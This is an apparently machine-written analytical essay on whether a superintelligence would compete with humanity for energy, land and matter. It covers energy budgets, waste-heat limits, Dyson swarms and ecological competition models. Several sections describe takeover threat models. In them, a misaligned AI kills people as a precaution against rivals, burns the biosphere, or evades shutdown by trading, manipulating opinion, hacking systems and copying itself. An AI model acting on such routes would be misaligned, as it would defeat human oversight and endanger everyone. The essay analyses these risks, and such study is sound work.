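# Would a Superintelligence Compete with Humanity for Resources? The Evidence from Physics, Biology, History, Economics and AI

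## The threat, the three objections to it, and the terms needed

Some AI researchers expect that a superintelligence, an AI much better than people at almost every cognitive task, would compete with humanity for resources and that humanity would lose. People need energy, land, water and materials to live, and machines also need energy, land and materials. If a superintelligence wanted a great deal of these for its own purposes, people might not have enough left to live on. Sceptics answer that there is plenty for both. The dispute is about physical quantities, how competition works among species and in economies, and what such an AI would want.

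In its simplest form, the threat involves no hostility. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that when AI systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to "die as a side effect". Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, think this is by far the most likely result of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of schools of thought, similarly describes the decisive moment as a choice to divert resources away from human use.

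In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) agree that an AI could cause catastrophic harm without hating humanity. But they argue that the usefulness of resources depends on the AI's objective and environment, and that great capability alone does not show that an AI would tend to accumulate them.

### Terms

The cognitive tasks in the definition of *superintelligence* include planning, research and engineering. MIRI's *The Problem* also includes economic and military superiority in its definition. The purely cognitive definition suits the question better, because an AI that is already ahead of humanity economically and militarily has, by definition, won much of the competition for resources.

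*Resource competition* means that two parties draw on the same limited supply, so that what one takes the other cannot use. Two people in a large room both need air but do not compete for it. Parties can compete without wanting opposite things. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two are probably still at odds.

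A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants as a means to another goal. A climber who wants to reach the summit, for example, also wants a rope. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, because energy and money help with most projects.

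A *misaligned AI* is an AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The difference might be small, and the AI need not be malicious. In an *AI takeover*, misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world. Takeover and resource competition can each happen without the other. For example, an AI might take over and leave people fed and housed, or people might lose their land and electricity to AI systems that never seized anything.

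### Four routes to harm

Discussions of the threat often conflate several ways people could die or lose their livelihoods. These need to be considered separately, because evidence against one can be irrelevant to another.

The AI might take something people use. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that the biosphere contains energy, which an AI could burn as fuel. It could also build a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical cloud of collectors around the Sun that would capture most of its light, and the Earth would then freeze. Both cases are competition in the strict sense, because people could not eat crops the AI had burned or grow food with sunlight it had captured.

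A second possibility is that the AI destroys the human habitat as a side effect. This would usually happen during an *industrial expansion*, a very fast growth of factories, power plants and computers that machines build and run. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares at length, finds it much more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate than that a Dyson swarm would block the sunlight. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also lists industrial expansion among the main reasons why people might die. This is not strictly competition, because the AI ruins the climate without having any use for a mild one. Waste heat is a borderline case, because a planet can shed only so much heat and people and machines share that limited capacity.

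An AI might also kill people as a precaution. MIRI argues that people who get in the way of an AI's goal are obstacles, just as a wall would be. Soares adds that a humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Redwood Research notes that killing many people could make a takeover more likely to succeed or help the AI systems keep power afterwards. These accounts describe a conflict over control, so an AI could have a motive to kill even if it had all the energy it wanted.

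Finally, AI systems could price people out of markets. If they do every job more cheaply than people can, wages fall, while the same systems or their owners bid for land and electricity. Raymond Douglas, a co-author of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Woodhouse in *The Slow Way* that with capable enough AI "there won't be anything that only humans can do". This is also competition in the strict sense, though people lose resources by being outbid rather than by force. An AI seeking what people own may be able to choose between trading and stealing, and *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models that choice.

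Abundance, if it is real, is a good reply to the worry that an AI would take resources from people or outbid them. It helps less with habitat damage, which a larger supply of energy could make worse, and it does not address an AI that kills people as a precaution. This matters because Christiano thinks an indifferent AI that kills people for their resources is possible but less likely than several other dangers. One is war between AI systems. Moving a few days faster hardly changes the total resources AI systems can get in the long run, but it can win one system a much larger share, so a system at war may seize resources from people that it would otherwise leave alone. Another is a weak AI that kills people during a takeover because it has no gentler way to make itself safe from them.

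### The sceptical argument in premises

The case against the threat is a composite, and different sceptics supply different parts of it. Put together, it runs:

1. People use a tiny share of the energy available.
2. Less efficient species live alongside humans.
3. Resources running out did not stop past changes of technology.
4. Therefore a superintelligence would have no reason to take what people need.

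Physics and astronomy can test premise 1 by measurement. In a speech covered by TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber said that most resources lie in space, outside the "thin film of biosphere", and that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He also predicted that the rest of the sunlight will not keep escaping unused, because self-improving AIs will set their own goals and expand outward. Schmidhuber therefore sees the abundance that makes humanity's share look trivial as a reason to expect collection on an enormous scale. Measuring the total supply cannot establish where the collectors would be or whether they would shade the Earth.

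Premise 2 is a question for ecology. Grace, listing gaps in the case for AI risk, notes that species of every level of intelligence exist and that elephants do not rule gnats. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of bees, which people could eradicate if they thought it worth the effort. These examples show that a large difference in power does not by itself lead to extinction. They are weaker as evidence about competition, since elephants and gnats mostly want different things. *The Limits to AIs* similarly argues that bonobos never competed directly with people, because people have no interest in living in the trees of a hot, humid forest. Ecology can describe the conditions under which species that want the same thing continue to share it.

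The evidence for premise 3 comes from economic history. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), the economist Noah Smith explains that he is not very afraid that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) excerpts his claim that as societies grew richer, their consumption of goods levelled off and shifted towards services, so they burden natural resources less. Even if that is right, people directed those changes, and it was their appetite for goods that levelled off. A resource can also change hands without running out, and the amount that remains does not help those who depended on it.

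*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of claims, records one speaker's short version of the whole argument: superintelligence speeds up material progress, which brings radical abundance, which eases the trade-offs that scarcity had forced.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the argument needs an unstated step from "resources are plentiful" to "the AI will leave ours alone". A large supply elsewhere does not by itself give an AI a reason to leave the supply here. Soares argues that if the biosphere holds more energy than extracting it takes, an AI wholly indifferent to people can gain by harvesting both the biosphere and the Sun, even if the Sun holds far more. Yudkowsky makes the same point with money in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which answers people who want to speed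 AI up and expect a big solar system to keep the Earth safe. His example is that Bernard Arnault will not give you $77 just because he has $170 billion.

Several additions would repair the argument:

- Taking what people use might cost the AI more than it yields.
- The AI's goals might be modest enough that beyond some point more resources do nothing for it.
- Some other party might be able to stop it.
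- The AI might care about people a little.

Settling these points requires theory about goals, economic models of trade and seizure, and experiments on what AI systems seek, rather than facts about how much energy exists. It also requires estimates of the *cost of sparing humanity*, the share of its attainable resources that an AI would give up by leaving people alive.

Christiano puts most weight on the possibility that the AI cares a little, and here premise 1 matters after all. If sparing humanity would take only a tiny share of the AI's resources, then a tiny preference for doing so is enough. Christiano notes that human societies would spend small sums on many things they care about only faintly, including the good treatment of fictional characters. That is a fair reply to the Arnault comparison, though a faint preference *against* people would be just as decisive. Soares thinks that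 getting an AI to care even slightly, in a way that survives great increases in capability, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment.

Smith does not rely on the unstated step either. In the same excerpt, Smith proposes speeding up the development of space, an environment far less hostile to machines than to people, to minimise "actual, real competition over scarce resources". On that view, policy would bring about the separation between what people need and what machines need.

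### The *Noema* article and the reply to it

In 2023 four AI researchers, three at universities in Montreal and one at Google, published a sceptical essay in the magazine *Noema*. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues were responding to a public statement by prominent AI scientists that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They consider extinction by a superintelligence extremely unlikely, though not impossible, and argue that making it a priority would draw attention away from existing harms such as mass surveillance and disinformation.

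Their central argument starts from biology, where they say one species causes the extinction of another in one of three ways: by competing with it for resources, by hunting and over-consuming it, or by altering the climate or its ecological niche. They deny that superior intelligence decides such cases. In their view, AI does not compete with people for resources, because people provide its energy, raw materials and chips. Nor can it physically hunt people; to kill them in large numbers, it would need autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, which governments can decline to build. They add that AI's effect on the climate is up to people, since "data centers do not build themselves".

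The claim is that none of the three applies to AI "as it stands", and the qualification matters because Richards and colleagues concede that a superintelligence might decide people are superfluous or a drain on resources if mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and the logistics between them were all fully automatic. They expect the road to such an economy to be long, with each major step a checkpoint at which people can intervene. The biology supports the essay's claim that AI does not compete with us now, but not this forecast. The biological list also leaves out two dangers. No species has exterminated another to stop it from building a rival or priced another out of a market, so past extinctions are no guide to either.

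The scholarly reply came from Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Swoboda and colleagues published it in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026. They reconstruct the essay's reasoning, together with similar remarks by Steven Pinker and Eric Schmidt, as an argument from checkpoints. A dangerous superintelligence can arise only if people:

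- build it;
- give up control of the resources it needs;
- automate the whole economy;
- give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- fail to switch it off.

People can intervene at every one of these points, and therefore they can prevent the catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues object that all but the first of these checkpoints come after the superintelligence exists, when it is probably too late. An AI that greatly exceeds people in planning and persuasion could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, break into critical systems and spread copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. They think the decision whether to build it at all is a more promising place to intervene. But that requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and to cooperate in not building it, and they doubt both. As evidence they cite the open letter of 2023 that asked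 AI companies to pause for six months, which no leading company did. (One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published that letter.)

The reply is more convincing about the off switch than about material dependence. Money from clever trading buys chips and electricity only as long as people dig the ore, run the factories and repair the power lines. Swoboda and colleagues show how a superintelligence might come to command human labour, but not how it could do without it. While it needs that labour, it has a reason to keep people alive, at least those who do the work. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that full automation could remove that reason, and the two sides disagree about whether anyone would stop the process before then.

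## Energy and matter: what people use and what exists

The first premise of the sceptical argument is that people use a tiny share of the available energy. Whether this is true depends on what counts as available. Human energy use is tiny compared with the Sun's output, but people already take a large part of what grows on land, which is the source of most food.

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules (600 billion billion joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts, or 19 trillion watts. Demand has grown sixfold in 75 years, doubling about every 29 years.

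### The share of sunlight

The US Department of Energy (2016) puts the sunlight striking the Earth at 173,000 terawatts, about 9,000 times the rate at which people use energy. The Sun's total output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 20 trillion times human use. *Nominal values for selected solar and planetary quantities* (Prša, Harmanec and colleagues, 2016) explains this value for the Sun's output, which the International Astronomical Union adopted as a standard.

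The Earth intercepts very little of this output because it is small and far away. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance *d* of 149.6 million kilometres, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth, with a radius *r* of about 6,378 kilometres, blocks a disc with an area of π*r*². Its share is therefore *r*²/(4*d*²), or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is one part in 2.2 billion. Multiplying this share by the Sun's output gives about 174,000 terawatts, which agrees well with the Department of Energy's figure.

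### The shares of plants, land and water

*Net primary production* is the plant matter that photosynthesis adds each year, minus what the plants use themselves. Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025), in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, estimated how much of it people appropriate on land. They modelled what would grow if nobody used the land, then counted as appropriated both what people harvest and the growth lost because people converted the land to other uses. In 2020 the potential growth contained 62.3 billion tonnes of carbon, and people appropriated 11.7 billion tonnes, or 19%. The share was 36% in Europe and 14% in North America. On cropland it was 68%.

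*How Circular Can the Chemical Industry Sector Be(come)?* cites a higher estimate, 30%, from research on planetary boundaries, which are proposed limits to human pressure on the Earth. That research uses as its baseline the plant growth of the Holocene, the mild period since the last ice age. *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* puts this baseline at 55 billion tonnes of carbon a year and the safe limit at about a tenth of that. The different baseline explains little of the gap between the estimates, since 11.7 billion tonnes would be only 21% of 55 billion. The higher estimate must also count more plant matter as appropriated. On either estimate, people take well over the proposed limit.

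Crops and grazing occupy about 48% of the 131.6 million square kilometres of land that Matej and colleagues mapped, with 15.7 million under crops and 47.1 million classed as grazing land. Their grazing category is broad and includes open woodland that people may hardly use. But the total also includes deserts and other barren ground, and farming's share would be higher if these were excluded.

People withdraw about 9% of the world's renewable fresh water supply each year. Smart Water Magazine's *Global water under pressure*, using data from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), puts that supply at 5,326 cubic metres per person, or about 43,000 cubic kilometres. A Voronoi chart (2025), also based on FAO data, puts withdrawals at 3,918 cubic kilometres a year, 69% of them for agriculture. These global averages are a poor guide to local conditions. Northern Africa has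 only 565 cubic metres per person, and Our World in Data's *Annual freshwater withdrawals* (2026) notes that withdrawals can exceed the renewable supply where people desalinate seawater or pump from aquifers that do not refill.

People use a much larger share of plant growth than of sunlight, mainly because plants store very little of the light that reaches the Earth. At about 40 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, all the potential plant growth on land amounts to roughly 80 terawatts, less than 0.05% of the sunlight striking the planet. People appropriate about 15 terawatts of this growth, close to the 19 terawatts they get from fuels and electricity. The percentages differ because the total for sunlight is about two thousand times the total for plant growth. Kleidon (2020), in *What limits photosynthesis?*, observes that photosynthesis captures far less energy than thermodynamics would allow.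 He proposes that thermodynamics limits it indirectly, through the exchange of materials that plants need.

Collecting sunlight on the ground takes land, as farming does. Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere averages about 340 watts per square metre over day and night and the whole globe. Panels that turned a fifth of this into electricity would yield 68 watts per square metre, and less in practice because air and clouds block some of the light. Supplying the 19 terawatts people use today would therefore take at least 280,000 square kilometres of panels, about 0.2% of the Earth's land. After six doublings of energy use, the panels would need more space than all the world's cropland, though they could stand in deserts or float at sea.

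### What a human body needs

A human body uses about 100 watts, including about 20 for the brain. Eight billion bodies use 0.8 terawatts, and *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives the same figure. The economy uses about 2,400 watts per person, or 24 times what the body needs.

Food production also uses far more energy than people get from it. In Matej and colleagues' data, the harvest from cropland and grazing land contained about 8.6 billion tonnes of carbon in 2020. This is equivalent to 11 terawatts, nearly fourteen times what human bodies burn. Much of the difference goes to livestock, crop residues, losses and products other than food. Even if all food came from cropland, human bodies would use less than one part in 6,000 of the roughly 5,300 terawatts of sunlight arriving above that land.

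The brain uses only 20 watts, and most of the waste occurs in the chain that supplies it with food. In principle, keeping people alive could therefore take much less energy than they use today. But the same inefficiency makes farmland attractive to anyone who wants electricity rather than food. From the same sunlight, a 20%-efficient solar panel delivers over a thousand times as much usable energy as cropland delivers to human bodies.

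### Waste heat

Heat also limits how much energy people can use on Earth, however large the supply. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A power station loses much of its fuel's energy as heat, and the electricity it sends out turns to heat in motors, lamps and computers. The planet can shed this heat only by radiating it to space.

If machines release more heat, the Earth warms until it again radiates as much heat as it gains. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature (in kelvins), so a body radiating 1% more heat is about 0.25% hotter on that scale.

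The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that strikes it and absorbs the remaining 122,000 terawatts. Suppose that fusion or fission plants released a tenth of that amount, or 12,200 terawatts, which is a little over nine doublings from today's energy use. The Earth would have to radiate 10% more heat than before. Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, the Earth's temperature would rise by 2.4%. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvins, or −18 °C, so the increase would be about 6 °C. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, apply the same rule to the average surface temperature of 288 kelvins and get nearly 7 °C. Neither figure includes feedbacks from a changing climate, and Balbi and Lingam expect the true warming to be greater.

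Waste heat is a minor problem today. Balbi and Lingam put it at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, against 2.7 watts for the greenhouse gases that people have added. But they quote the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who calculated in 1969 that at the growth rates of the time, heat from human activity would rival the energy from the Sun in less than two hundred years. They also cite a rough projection by Chaisson (2008) of about 10 °C of warming in 350 years.

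To check their formula, Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations that Flanner published in 2009. For industrial regions in 2100, the formula gives 0.36 °C of warming from waste heat, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. That is about as close as a simple formula can be expected to get, though its estimate is again low.

Balbi and Lingam take three levels of warming from other research. Warming of about 6 °C might collapse biodiversity worldwide, and at about 12 °C heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. With about 42 °C of warming, the planet could begin to lose its oceans. Balbi and Lingam conclude that if energy use grows by around 1% a year, an Earth-like planet stays habitable for no more than about a thousand years after that growth begins. Even if greater efficiency cut waste heat tenfold, it would postpone each limit by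 only a little over three doublings of energy use.

Solar power collected on the ground adds less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that light anyway. The electricity still turns into heat, but the ground under the panels absorbs correspondingly less. The extra heat comes only from light that would otherwise have been reflected back to space. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, with perfectly black and efficient panels, this extra heat is 30% of the energy collected. Collecting 12,200 terawatts this way would warm the Earth by about 2 °C instead of 6 °C.

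Real panels add more heat than perfectly efficient ones because, at 20% efficiency, they need five times the area for the same output. If they replaced ground as reflective as the planet's average, the extra heat would be one and a half times the electricity they produced. Over dark ground or water, the effect would be much smaller. Sunlight that satellites or mirrors send down from space adds to what the Earth already receives, so all of it counts as extra heat, like the heat from a fusion plant.

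Fusion and fission reactors would therefore compete with people for the planet's limited capacity to shed heat, while ground-based solar panels would compete with them for its surface. Black panels over the entire planet could absorb all 173,000 terawatts of incoming sunlight, but they would warm the planet by roughly 25 °C and leave no light for crops.

Balbi and Lingam mention two ways around the heat limit. One is to put sunshades in space or reflective particles in the air, which would also leave less light for solar panels. The other is to move energy use into space, where radiators can spread over a much larger area. Both depend on someone wanting to keep the Earth cool. The 6 °C and 12 °C limits apply to living things, and many machines could keep running beyond them.

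### Matter, and the physics of a Dyson swarm

A Dyson swarm would collect far more sunlight than the Earth does, but it would need a great deal of material. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take roughly the mass of the Earth. A partial swarm would need less. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated that a swarm at 2.13 times the Earth's distance, built with 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon (about 2% of the Earth's mass), could turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity. That would be some 800 billion times the energy people use in all forms today.

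Living things are a negligible source of material for such a project. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) puts the mass of the biosphere at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ kilograms, at least ten million times less than the mass of Peters's silicon. The biosphere would be more useful as fuel. If all of it were dry plant matter at 18 megajoules per kilogram, burning it would release as much energy as people now use in 30 to 300 years. But the Earth receives that much energy from the Sun in one to twelve days. Soares's suggestion that an AI might burn the biosphere for energy is therefore more plausible early in an industrial expansion, before there are many solar collectors.

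The effect on the Earth would depend on where the collectors orbited. Collectors inside the Earth's orbit would shade the planet. If they blocked a tenth of the sunlight in every direction, the Earth would cool by about 7 °C under the fourth-root rule, again before feedbacks. Collectors beyond the Earth's orbit would let sunlight reach the planet but would also radiate heat back towards it. Peters found that only a sphere beyond the Earth's orbit could stay cool enough for its panels to work and still let life persist on Earth. Even his partial swarm would warm the Earth by a little under 3 °C.

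An inner swarm could also leave a gap that lets sunlight reach the Earth. The Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so the swarm would have to give up at least that much. The gap would have to cover a much larger fraction of the swarm's sphere, because the Sun is a wide disc and light reaches the Earth from all of it. If the swarm were halfway between the Sun and the Earth, the gap would cover about five millionths of the sphere, roughly ten thousand times the Earth's share of the light. Collectors farther out could recover most of the light that passed through the gap and missed the Earth. Whether an AI would leave such a gap depends on its goals.

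No solid structure the size of such a swarm could survive, according to *Dust to Dust* (2026), so the collectors would have to orbit separately. *Ground to Dust* (2025) calculates that if they filled the sky on random orbits with nobody steering them, each would hit another within about one orbit. The fragments would smash more collectors, and the swarm would destroy itself in about a year. Disturbances from the collectors' own gravity would build up much more slowly, over about a thousand orbits.

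Better designs may avoid this. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) identifies arrangements of reflectors whose orbits are stable without steering, and suggests stacking the orbits in parallel planes to reduce collisions. Any builder would start almost from nothing, because the solar panels people have put into Earth orbit block only about 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's light.

### Which limits come first

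Freeman Dyson, the physicist who proposed these structures in 1960, considered the largest projects that the laws of physics would allow. He wrote that "I do not need to discuss questions of motivation". Physical accounts of energy and matter also leave out motivation. They can show the size of each supply and how much growth separates one limit from the next, but they cannot predict who will take each supply or in what order.

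The table starts from today's 19 terawatts. The three warming rows use Balbi and Lingam's formula and assume that the energy does not come from sunlight collected on the ground. The last column assumes the average growth rate of the past 75 years.

| Limit | Power (terawatts) | Doublings from today | Years at past growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels cover an area equal to all cropland | 1,100 | 6 | 170 |
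| Waste heat warms the Earth by 6 °C | 10,500 | 9 | 260 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 12 °C | 21,600 | 10 | 290 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 42 °C | 88,000 | 12 | 350 |
| Energy use equals all sunlight striking the Earth | 173,000 | 13 | 380 |
| Energy use equals the output of Peters's partial swarm | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 40 | 1,150 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 44 | 1,280 |

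According to Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*, Dyson's argument started from growth of 1% a year. At that rate, energy use would reach the Sun's total output in about 3,000 years. Growth might be far faster in an industrial expansion. If machines built more machines quickly enough for energy use to double every year, each doubling in the table would take one year.

If growth stays on Earth, it reaches the limits that matter to people about thirty doublings before anyone needs even 4% of the Sun's output. The abundant resources in space would protect people only if industry moved there early enough. Space offers uninterrupted sunlight and room for radiators, but the mines, factories and power lines are all on Earth. If growth moved off the planet after six doublings, waste heat would have warmed Earth by less than 1 °C, compared with more than 10 °C if it moved after ten.

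## Ecology: when species share resources, which survive

The second premise of the sceptical argument is that less efficient species live alongside humans. Millions do, but most need different resources than people do. For a superintelligence that wants the same land and energy as people, the premise is relevant only if species with the same needs also tend to live together. Whether they do depends on how far their needs overlap and how large the stronger population can grow, and less on efficiency than the premise suggests.

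### Competitive exclusion

*Competitive exclusion* is the disappearance of one species because another takes the same limiting resource, the one whose shortage stops a population from growing. In the idealised case, if two species depend on exactly the same limiting resource, even a slight advantage for one causes the other to die out or change its way of life. Real species usually differ somewhat in what they eat, where they live or when they are active. These niche differences let them coexist because each species then competes more with its own kind than with the other.

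The Lotka–Volterra competition equations describe this for two species with populations N₁ and N₂:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ (1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁)/K₂)

Each r is the rate at which a species grows when both are rare. Each K is a *carrying capacity*, the largest population of a species that the environment can support without the other species. The effect of the second species on the first is a₁₂. If it is 0.5, two members of the second species limit the first species' growth as much as one more of its own members would. The effect of the first species on the second is a₂₁.

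When both populations are steady and above zero, the equations give:

N₁ = (K₁ − a₁₂K₂)/(1 − a₁₂a₂₁)

N₂ = (K₂ − a₂₁K₁)/(1 − a₁₂a₂₁)

Suppose two species have carrying capacities of 1,000 and 500. The second species' effect on the first is 0.5, and the first's effect on the second is 0.4. They coexist at populations of about 938 and 125. The second survives, but with only a quarter of the population it would have alone.

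If the first species' capacity rises to 1,250 and the overlap stays the same, the first species at its full number uses up 0.4 × 1,250 = 500 of the second's places. That is all of them, so the second dies out. The first species has more members than before, but it has not become hostile, and each member takes no more than it did.

| Capacity of the first species | Its effect on the second | First species settles at | Second species settles at |
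|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 938 | 125 |
| 1,250 | 0.4 | 1,250 | 0 |
| 1,250 | 0.2 | 1,111 | 278 |
| 2,500 | 0.2 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 999,750 | 500 |

Every time the first species' capacity doubles, the overlap must halve to keep the second species safe. If that capacity starts at 1,000 and doubles ten times, the second species survives only if the overlap is below about 0.0005. An industrial expansion could double the capacity of machines many times, so people could not rely on an overlap that was harmless at the start. But the overlap is an average, and it would fall as capacity grew if most of the growth took nothing people use, as with solar collectors far from Earth that do not shade the planet.

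### The species that can live on the least

The ecologist David Tilman proposed a rule for predicting which species will survive when several compete for a single resource. Each species has a level of the resource, called R*, at which its births balance its deaths. The species with the lowest R* survives, because its population keeps growing until the resource is too scarce to sustain the others.

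Suppose a species grows by a fraction g each day when the resource is plentiful and by half as much when the resource is at level h, and loses a fraction m of its members each day. Its R*, the resource level at which growth equals losses, is then mh/(g − m). Suppose two species each lose 20% a day. The first has g = 1 and h = 10, so its R* is 2.5. The second has half the maximum growth rate, with g = 0.5, but copes better with scarcity, with h = 2, so its R* is about 1.3. The first species dominates while the resource is plentiful but dies out once the second has drawn the resource down below 2.5.

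A species that gets little growth from each unit of a resource can have a lower R* than a more efficient one if it absorbs the resource much faster, so efficiency does not determine which species survives either. The formula also leaves out intelligence and fighting ability. Many experiments with plankton have confirmed the rule, but fewer have tested it on larger organisms. With two limiting resources, such as nitrogen and phosphorus, two species can coexist if each has the lower R* for a different one.

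For people and machines, then, the important question is which could keep going in the poorest conditions the other might create. Machines that tolerate heat could keep running on an Earth too warm for farming, even if each used far more energy than a person. However, the rule assumes that species affect each other only through the resource. An AI that could fence off farmland or cut a power line would not have to outlast people when supplies are low.

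### How often competition causes extinction

In nature, competition between species seldom seems to end in extinction. People have moved thousands of species to new places, which amounts to a large but uncontrolled experiment. Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, reviewed what happened to the species already there. Introduced predators and diseases had caused many well-documented extinctions, especially on islands and in lakes, but surprisingly few could be attributed to competition. Davis acknowledged that competition might take longer to cause extinctions, but thought it unlikely to become a common cause.

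*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, a later review, also reports that alien predators are far more likely than alien competitors to eliminate a native species. It cites a count in which invasive alien species contributed to 261 of 782 animal extinctions, more than any other cause. The ecologists Sax and Gaines looked at every documented vertebrate extinction linked to an invader and found that introduced predators such as foxes, cats and rats accounted for four-fifths of them, The New York Times reported in 2008. Sax explained, "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives". A competitor, by contrast, usually does worse than its rival in some places, so the rival can survive there.

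The causes also combine. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* finds that invasive species have killed off birds mainly by eating them, their eggs or their chicks, but it also describes how pigs in Hawaii harm native birds without eating them or competing for anything they need. The pigs' foraging alters the forest in ways that help introduced mosquitoes spread, and the mosquitoes carry malaria to the birds.

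One explanation for why competition rarely drives species extinct is that every species faces trade-offs. A plant that puts its energy into producing and spreading seeds has less left for competing where it stands, so good colonisers tend to be poor competitors, and each kind finds places to live. Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, point out that when species migrated to new continents in the distant past, competition caused few if any extinctions. They then modelled what would happen if one species escaped the trade-off.

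Catford and colleagues modelled 20 plant species, ranked from the best competitor to the worst, that coexist across many sites. They gave the tenth-ranked species an extra supply of seeds from outside, as gardeners and farmers do for the plants they grow. Of the ten species below it, three died out with a small supply, five with twice as much and seven with four times as much. The pattern held in 250 simulated communities. Lowering the tenth species' death rate, as might happen when a plant leaves its diseases behind, had a similar effect. The extinctions came only after a gradual shift in numbers. These results come from theory, not observation, and Catford and colleagues stress that most introduced species never displace others.

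A superintelligence would by definition escape most cognitive trade-offs, though physical ones might still limit it. The model also casts doubt on the argument in the *Noema* essay by Richards and colleagues that AI is not a competitor because people supply what it needs. In the model, this kind of outside supply turns a harmless population into one that displaces others. A temporary supply did less damage, and most populations might eventually recover from it. This fits the essay's view that people can still intervene, provided they cut off the supply.

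### People as the competitor

Competition is hard to separate from habitat destruction when people are the stronger species. Farmers who replace a forest with wheat take the land, light and water that the forest's animals depended on. This is resource competition, but conservation biologists record it as a change in land use. Reviews of introduced species therefore provide little evidence of how often people eliminate other species by taking their resources.

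Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, ranked the ways people harm other species. They screened 45,162 studies and kept 163, most of which covered only damage since 1970. Each compared at least two causes, so a cause would not rank highly just because many people had studied it. Changes in land and sea use came first, mainly because of the spread and intensification of farming. Direct exploitation, such as fishing, logging and hunting, came second, though the gap was not statistically significant. Pollution was third. Climate change and invasive species did significantly less damage than either of the top two.

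The order varied with the setting, and in the sea exploitation came first and climate change second. Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against the overall ranking. Bellard, Marino and Courchamp (2022), in *Ranking threats to biodiversity and why it doesn't matter*, argue that such rankings are of little use for conservation and may mislead policymakers. The broad result is still informative about how a dominant species harms others, because it shows that on land, taking over the space that other species live in has done more damage than killing them directly.

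*Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) describes a University of Arizona study by Saban and Wiens of 912 species that died out in the past 500 years. Most had lived only on islands, where extinctions were most often linked to invasive species. Most species at risk today live on mainlands and face habitat destruction. Saban and Wiens found that extinction rates in plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have since fallen, partly because people have worked to save species.

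The study drew on data for almost 2 million species, so the 912 losses are less than 0.05% of the total. This is the best evidence for the coexistence premise, because one species dominates the planet and the vast majority of the others still exist. But the figure is a count of species, and a species can survive with a small fraction of its former population.

### What happened to mammals

Biomass, the total weight of living things, gives a better idea of how resources have shifted. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals now weigh about 60 million tonnes, a drop of 70%, according to the Weizmann Institute in Israel, where much of the research took place.

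The total weight of wild marine mammals also fell by about 70%, but only about 2% of their species died out. If the human population fell by the same 70%, there would be 5.6 billion fewer people, and *Homo sapiens* would still count as a surviving species.

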